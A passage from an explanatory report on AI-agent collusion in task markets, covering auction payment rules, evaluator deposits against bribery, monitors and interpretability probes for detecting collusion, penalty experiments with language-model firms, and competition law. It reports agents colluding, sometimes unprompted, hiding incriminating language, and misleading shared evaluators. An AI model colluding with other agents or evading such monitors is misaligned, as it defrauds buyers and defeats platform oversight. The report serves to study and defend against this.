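The simulations described earlier also included a version of the new auction that flagged each bidder by the toss of a coin. The table gives the worst result for revenue, total welfare or independent bidders' welfare when between 10% and 90% of bidders colluded. Results are percentages of the corresponding result under VCG without collusion.

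| Auction | Values evenly spread | A few very high values |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 49% | 39% |
| Posted price | 24% | 38% |
| New auction with coin-toss labels | 80% | 57% |

Even random labels help, because the auction ignores about half of the colluders when it sets the price. But the simulated market had 11 bidders for every item, and the designers assumed that the auctioneer knew how bidders' values were distributed. A platform with three suitable agents and little history would have neither advantage. The simulated colluders also couldn't influence their labels, whereas an operator that knew what the classifier looked for could try to avoid detection.

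### Verifying costs after the work

Paolo Penna and Carmine Ventre showed that if a platform can verify some facts after the work is done, it can combine efficiency with resistance to coalitions, even when their members exchange side payments.

The rule that reimburses verified costs and pays every agent a share of the welfare can resist coalitions. Suppose A, B and C each receive 5% of the welfare that a task produces. A does the work at a cost of 30, and the welfare is 70. The buyer reimburses A's cost and pays each agent 3.5, for a total of 40.5. If B reports 60, nothing changes. If the three agents arrange for C to do the work, the welfare falls to 40 and each agent's share falls to 2. A coalition of any size receives a fixed percentage of the welfare, so it gains most when the platform finds the best assignment. Honest reports from the coalition lead to that assignment if the agents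 outside it are also honest.

The rule has two weaknesses in a market for AI agents. An agent collects another 3.5 for each extra name it uses, so the platform has to prevent false names by other means. Colluders can also disguise side payments as costs. If B charges A 20 for a code review that costs B only 5, the invoice is genuine, but the platform reimburses 15 too much. To catch this, the platform would have to check whether A needed the review and whether the price was fair.

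### When members don't know each other's costs

Under the impossibility results, collusion counts as a threat whenever some pair with particular costs could profit from it. In practice, the pair also has to recognize the opportunity. In 1997, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort began a line of research in which a colluding group's agreement must give its members reasons to join and to be honest with one another. Gorelkina (2018), in *Collusion via Information Sharing and Optimal Auctions*, adds that all the members must know that the agreement gives them these reasons, know that the others know it, and so on.

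Uncertainty about another agent's cost can prevent collusion when accepting a bribe means giving up possible profit. Suppose only A and B are suitable for a task with a posted price of 50, A's cost is 30, and the platform chooses at random if both are willing. If A's operator knows that B's cost is 45, it can profitably pay B's operator anything between 2.5 and 10 to stay away. Now suppose it knows only that B's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If it offers 10, B's operator accepts whenever B's cost is above 30. But half the time B's cost is above 50, so B would have declined the task anyway. A's operator pays 7 on average for an average gain of only 2. Smaller bribes also lose money.

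A knockout inside the ring would waste less money on bribes, but it has a similar problem. If both agents' costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, an operator whose agent has a cost of 25 would expect to lose about 1 by joining. No agreement can always give the task to the cheaper agent, break even on average, and satisfy every type of operator. If the operators sign before they learn their costs, however, each expects to gain about 1 per task. A standing agreement covering many future tasks can therefore succeed even when an agreement for a single task would fail.

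Not knowing B's cost is much less of an obstacle to collusion under VCG, because B's operator gives up nothing by reporting 60. Suppose A's operator knows only that B's cost is equally likely to be 45 or 60. It can offer B's operator 1 for a report of 60. Half the time B's cost is already 60 and the money is wasted, but on average the report raises A's payment by 7.5. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price*, an analysis of second-price auctions, likewise finds that simple bribes can cause collusion even when bidders don't know each other's values.

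Resistance to collusion also depends on the number of colluders. Schummer describes a result by Jacques Crémer that, for choices between two outcomes, some Groves mechanisms resist every pair whose members don't know each other's types. They do so because an agreement that rewards one member for misreporting also tempts that member to claim a reward for a report it would have made anyway. Every Groves mechanism in this setting is vulnerable to groups of three, although two of the three can always cheat the third.

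Designers can do more if honesty only has to be optimal on average. Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim showed that, in a broad class of cases with risk-neutral participants, a designer can do as well as if collusion were impossible. It helps to fix the total paid to a ring for each assignment. *Auction design in the presence of collusion* (2008) explains that a ring will always choose the reports that give it the best total for a given assignment, so a designer can't make that total vary anyway. In *Coalition-proof full efficient implementation*, Safronov has each pair of participants compensate each other directly for the effects of their reports. Under certain conditions, a group then can't gain by misreporting if everyone outside it is honest.

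Requiring a ring's agreement to be incentive-compatible for its own members doesn't always give the designer more mechanisms to choose from. *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices* (Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick, 2024) applies this requirement to blockchain transaction fees. With a single bidder, posted prices are still the only mechanisms that qualify, provided the price isn't too high.

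A platform for AI agents shouldn't rely heavily on its operators knowing little about each other. Two operators that rent the same model at the same public price can estimate each other's computing costs well, and they can learn more from repeated tasks. They may know less about each other's spare capacity or the cost of human review.

The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | What it assumes | What it resists | What it gives up |
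|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price, a separate task for each agent | The platform roughly knows the costs | All coalitions, even with side payments | Worthwhile tasks when the price is wrong |
| Posted price, one task given at random | The platform roughly knows the costs | Attempts to raise the price | The cheapest agent, and fair chances for independent operators |
| Core-selecting payments | The platform can find the best assignment for many groups of agents | Collusion by agents that would lose if honest | Dominant-strategy truthfulness |
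| Reported coalitions | High fines and a known maximum price | False reports by declared coalitions | Money, since rings keep their gains and new ones have a reason to form |
| Side information | Mostly correct labels, many bidders and known patterns of costs | Manipulation by the colluders it identifies | Some efficiency, and fair treatment of operators it wrongly flags |
| Verified costs with shared welfare | Accurate checks of costs and results | All coalitions, if outsiders are honest | Dominant-strategy truthfulness and protection against false names |
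| Rules that rely on members' ignorance | Members don't know each other's costs when they agree | Coalitions that can't reach a workable agreement | Dominant-strategy truthfulness, and protection once members know each other well |

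## Deterring collusion with checks, penalties and law

Payment rules alone can't stop every profitable lie, so a platform may also have to check claims itself and punish the misconduct it can prove. Each measure works against only some lies or coalitions.

| Measure | What it can reach | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Exaggerated skill | False costs and hidden capacity |
| Attestation | Swapping in a weaker agent after the test | Changes to anything the hardware doesn't measure |
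| Deposits from evaluators | Operators who bribe evaluators | Honest mistakes that evaluators share |
| Deposits from bidders | Rings that the platform can prove | Reports that look honest |
| Exclusion | Operators with future business to lose | Operators who return under a new name |
| Monitoring | Rings that talk or leave a pattern | A loser that quietly reports a higher cost |

### Testing agents and identifying the one that was tested

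If a platform tests agents itself, it doesn't have to ask operators how often their agents succeed. In the earlier example with uncertain success, a task is worth 100, A has a 90% chance of success and a cost of 30, and B has a 70% chance and a cost of 20. With success rates taken from the platform's tests, the operators report only their costs, and VCG payments make honest cost reports optimal again. The platform still has to pay by results to keep operators from skipping a human review.

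The tests also have to include enough tasks. Luck would put B ahead of A about 20% of the time with 20 tasks per agent, but only about 3% of the time with 100. The tasks have to resemble the buyers' work, and the platform has to keep them secret so that operators can't prepare their agents for them.

An operator could still enter a strong model in the test and serve customers with a cheaper one. The attested evaluation described earlier can help prevent this. It uses a processor that isolates a program even from the machine's owner.

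1. The operator runs its agent on the secure processor during the test.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the operator can't extract.
3. The platform stores the fingerprint with the test result.
4. When the agent takes a job, the processor signs a new fingerprint, and the platform checks that the two match.

Sun and colleagues point out that a fingerprint of the model's weights doesn't cover the agent's tools and memory. An operator could therefore remove an expensive code-testing tool without changing the fingerprint. The result also becomes less informative as the mix of jobs changes.

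Checking the finished work protects the buyer only if payment depends on the check. Sun and colleagues tested this with a draft escrow standard, ERC-8183, on tasks whose answers a program could verify exactly. Their scripted cases included wrongful approvals, wrongful rejections and evaluators who never responded.

| Who decides | Incorrect work paid for | Correct work paid for |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator, at its discretion | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
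| A program that only the evaluator can start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program that the agent can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

An accurate check therefore doesn't guarantee an honest agent its fee if someone else can refuse to run it.

### Bribed evaluators

When no program can verify the work, people or models have to judge it, and an operator can bribe them. An evaluator that has posted no deposit risks only its future business, which may be worth almost nothing for a new account, even when the job is large.

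Sun and colleagues calculate the deposit needed to make bribery unprofitable. Suppose an operator would gain g if the platform accepted bad work, and acceptance requires t approving votes. Each false vote has a chance q of costing the evaluator its deposit b. A bribed evaluator then expects to lose qb and will want at least that much in return. Buying t votes costs at least tqb, so bribery doesn't pay if

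b > g/(tq).

If colluders would gain 900, must buy three votes and face a 30% chance of a penalty, the deposit must exceed 900/(3 × 0.3) = 1,000. At a deposit of 1,000, each bribe would have to be 300, and the three bribes would use up the gain.

The bound relies on several assumptions:

- Honest evaluators reject bad work.
- The platform chooses evaluators at random from accounts that have already paid, and holds a separate deposit for each job.
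- A false vote risks the deposit even if the bribery attempt fails.
- The coalition can't recover the forfeited money.
- Evaluators earn nothing extra from the platform by approving bad work.
- Bribed evaluators care only about their expected income, and operators keep their promises to pay them.

Above all, the platform must be able to prove misconduct. If it can prove only 3% of false votes, the deposit has to exceed 10,000, and if it can prove none, no deposit is large enough to deter them. Proof may be impossible for subjective work, because an evaluator who approves an ugly logo may have been bribed or may like it.

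Penalties also cost honest evaluators money. If the platform wrongly takes a deposit of 1,000 for 1% of honest votes, each honest evaluator loses an average of 10 per job, and the platform has to cover that loss or the evaluators will leave. Sun and colleagues add that punishing only wrongful approvals encourages evaluators to reject doubtful work.

Deposits used this way protect payment by results from operators who corrupt the judges. They don't deter A and B from agreeing on their cost reports, because A still does the work properly in that case.

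### Why more evaluators may not help

Adding evaluators makes bribery more expensive if it also raises the number of votes required. It does much less to reduce honest mistakes when the evaluators tend to make the same ones. Models from the same company may misread an answer in the same way, and different models may rely on the same faulty web page.

If each pair of evaluators has an error correlation of ρ, the share of wrong votes among n evaluators varies as much as it would among

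n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Seven evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 7/4 = 1.75. Adding more can never bring this number above 2.

If each evaluator is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of seven independent evaluators would be wrong about 3% of the time. If the seven instead all copy a single source in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the majority is wrong about 12% of the time. Even with a thousand evaluators, the majority would be wrong 10% of the time, because everyone copies the source in half of all cases and the source is wrong in a fifth of those.

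Sun and colleagues also had language models judge 120 answers that people had already rated. Qwen3.5 9B approved 19 of the 72 answers that fell below the standard. Gemma 4 E4B rejected none of those 19, and requiring its approval as well reduced the number to 17 only because it gave no usable verdict on two. Across committees of one to seven small models deciding by majority, the median number of bad approvals stayed between 44 and 45. Correlation between the models isn't the only reason larger committees didn't help, since five of the eight models approved more than half of the bad answers on their own.

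Shared errors also give an attacker an alternative to bribery. If an operator finds wording that misleads every evaluator built on the same model, it doesn't have to bribe any of them, so raising the deposit wouldn't stop it. A platform gains more from evaluators with different models and sources of information than from extra copies of one evaluator.

### Monitoring reports and conversations

A platform can look for collusion in what agents do, what they write and, if it has access, the computations inside their models.

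*Colosseum* compares the group's results with those it would achieve without collusion, and uses a language model to score how suspicious the agents' messages are, from 0 to 5. When the researchers told two agents to maximize their joint reward, the pair gained an advantage over the others in 15 of the 19 models tested, and the message score rose by at least one point in 15 of the 19. But the pair's advantage was not larger in models whose scores rose more (the correlation was −0.14), so suspicious messages were a poor guide to the damage.

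Without that instruction, a private channel gave the pair an advantage in 11 of 19 models. About half would show some advantage by chance, so this count is weak evidence of unprompted collusion.

Measuring the loss in total welfare would also miss VCG rings like that of A and B, because the work still goes to the cheapest agent. The platform would have to measure how the reports changed the payments, which requires knowing B's true cost.

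Reading private messages was more promising. In 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4-Mini, a monitor looked for deals about who would take which task and posted them where every agent could see them. The pair's average advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. However, the monitor was told to flag any such deal, harmful or not, so it would probably also flag agents with good reasons to divide up their work. *Colosseum* reports no false-alarm rate for it.

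Colluders can also avoid incriminating language. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) therefore uses probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it writes. Such probes separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly in early tests. But every colluder in those tests had been told to collude, and no honest agent had.

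In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested groups of agents that discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted, while a hidden subset tried to push through the worse option. They added agents that were told to collude but refused. The published probe could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing). Their version of another detector flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers, so both were mostly detecting the instruction to collude.

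This could still help a platform find operators who order their agents to collude, but it would also flag agents that disobeyed such an order. Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision itself by giving agents the same prompt and letting each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices did better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.73 after they removed the instruction from the agents' context.

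| Monitor, used before the vote | Collusion attempts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Reading every agent's public position | 5% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | 45% |

The public positions revealed little because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued openly for the group's preferred option.

A 1% false-alarm rate is less reassuring when collusion is rare. If 100 of 10,000 groups collude, the better monitor catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 99 honest groups, so about two thirds of its alarms are false. Such an alarm justifies examining prompts, messages and payments, but not confiscating a deposit. The false-alarm rate can also change when operators word their prompts differently, as Mohsin and Rahman found. Probes need access to each model's internals, which an operator may be unable or unwilling to provide.

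### Rules with and without enforcement

A written ban has little effect if agents profit from ignoring it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a ban with enforced rules in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the total quantity determines the price. Two language-model firms sold the same two products and could collude by dividing the market so that each dominated one product.

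The study ran 90 markets under each set of rules, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in pairs. It measured collusion by how much more the firms specialized, and how much more concentrated each product's sales were, than under competition.

| Rules | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 68.9% | 44.4% |
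| Enforced rules | 24.4% | 5.6% |

Under the enforced rules, a program checked each round for signs of collusion, such as synchronized changes in output, high concentration and specialization. It began with a warning, then imposed fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and could finally suspend a firm. Firms could earn back good standing. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions across 81 of the 90 markets.

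This is good evidence that language-model agents respond to penalties they can anticipate, but weaker evidence that enforcement ended collusion, because the same measures, specialization and concentration, triggered the fines and determined the study's collusion grades. The firms may have learned to stay below the thresholds and profit in another way. Their total profit fell by 16%, but the fines account for part of that. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose thresholds to keep false alarms low, but had no firms known to be honest with which to measure the false-alarm rate.

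They also state that a penalty deters collusion if the chance of punishment times the penalty is at least the profit from colluding. A and B gain 15 per task by colluding. If the platform can prove one false report in ten, a penalty of 150 removes the gain. With C in the ring, the gain is 55 and the penalty has to be 550. But the platform can't see B's true cost, so if the only evidence is that B reported 60, the chance of proof may be close to zero. The fines proposed for electricity trading assumed that the platform could see true costs.

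### Rewarding informants and excluding offenders

Colluders often have the evidence that the platform lacks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, propose taking a deposit from every agent that joins and using the deposits of proven colluders to reward whoever reports them. An informant also puts up a deposit, which it loses if the accusation is false. Cryptographic signatures hide the informant's identity, even from the platform.

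Suppose A's operator pays B's operator 7 for each false report. A reward of 10 would get B's operator to inform on a one-time deal. If the ring expected to continue for another 50 tasks, the reward would have to exceed 350. The ring can respond by making its members post collateral that they lose if anyone informs, a tactic the proposal considers. If B's operator has posted 200, the reward has to exceed 550.

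The platform also has to keep the reward well below the total fine. Otherwise a ring could collude, have one member report the others, and recover its losses through the reward. This would violate the bribery bound's assumption that forfeited money leaves the coalition.

Informants don't help against a single operator that owns both agents. They also help little when B has learned to report 60 without making a deal, because there is no agreement to reveal.

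Exclusion costs an operator its future profits, so it deters established operators more than those that can return under a new name. The agents that stay may also keep their colluding behaviour, as happened when Cahyono replaced one of two colluders.

### What competition law prohibits

A court can order operators to hand over prompts, messages and bank records, and can pursue an operator that has abandoned its account. But competition law depends heavily on whether separate firms reached some kind of understanding, so it treats the same false report differently according to how it came about.

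*Agreements between operators.* In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. Bid rigging is a crime, and prosecutors don't have to show that it raised prices. California's Cartwright Act has a similar prohibition. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation without a full agreement. EU fines can reach 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover. If A's operator pays B's operator to report 60, the arrangement is bid rigging, even though a language model submits the bid.

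These rules generally don't cover a single operator that reports under two names, because it hasn't made an agreement with a separate firm. The platform would have to rely on its contract with the operator or on fraud law.

Firms can also coordinate through shared pricing software, whose supplier collects their information and recommends prices to all of them. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other commercial terms. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of an unlawful agreement, and separately prohibits coercing anyone to adopt the price or terms the algorithm recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint under the Cartwright Act doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

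A bidding service that pooled A's and B's costs and advised both on their reports would probably meet the California definition. A language model rented by two operators, each giving it only its own costs, probably would not. In the European Union, sharing sensitive information through a common algorithm can also amount to a concerted practice.

If B learns from past auctions that reporting 60 costs it nothing, without any communication or agreement, the report is generally lawful under Section 1 and Article 101. AB 325 doesn't prohibit such independent learning either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that legal scholars think algorithms make parallel behaviour harder to distinguish from agreement. A platform that wants to prevent this coordination has to use its own rules and payments.

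The hardest case is an agreement that two agents reach in messages their operators neither requested nor read. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant working under a firm's direction or control, so the firm can't escape liability by saying the algorithm set the price. On this view, A's and B's operators would be liable for the agreement.

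American courts hold companies responsible for what employees do within the scope of their jobs, sometimes even when the employees disobeyed instructions. But software is not an employee or a legal person, so a court would have to decide whether an exchange between two programs counts as an agreement between their owners. An operator that discovered the programs' deal and kept the profit would be in a much weaker position than one that never knew. Prosecutors generally have to prove intent, so an operator that didn't know would be harder to convict of a crime.

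The platform and the model's developer are not automatically liable for the operators' agreement to collude, but a platform that knowingly helps them collude may be. A platform can make responsibility easier to establish by requiring operators to agree, when they join, to accept liability for their agents' reports and to keep their prompts and message logs.
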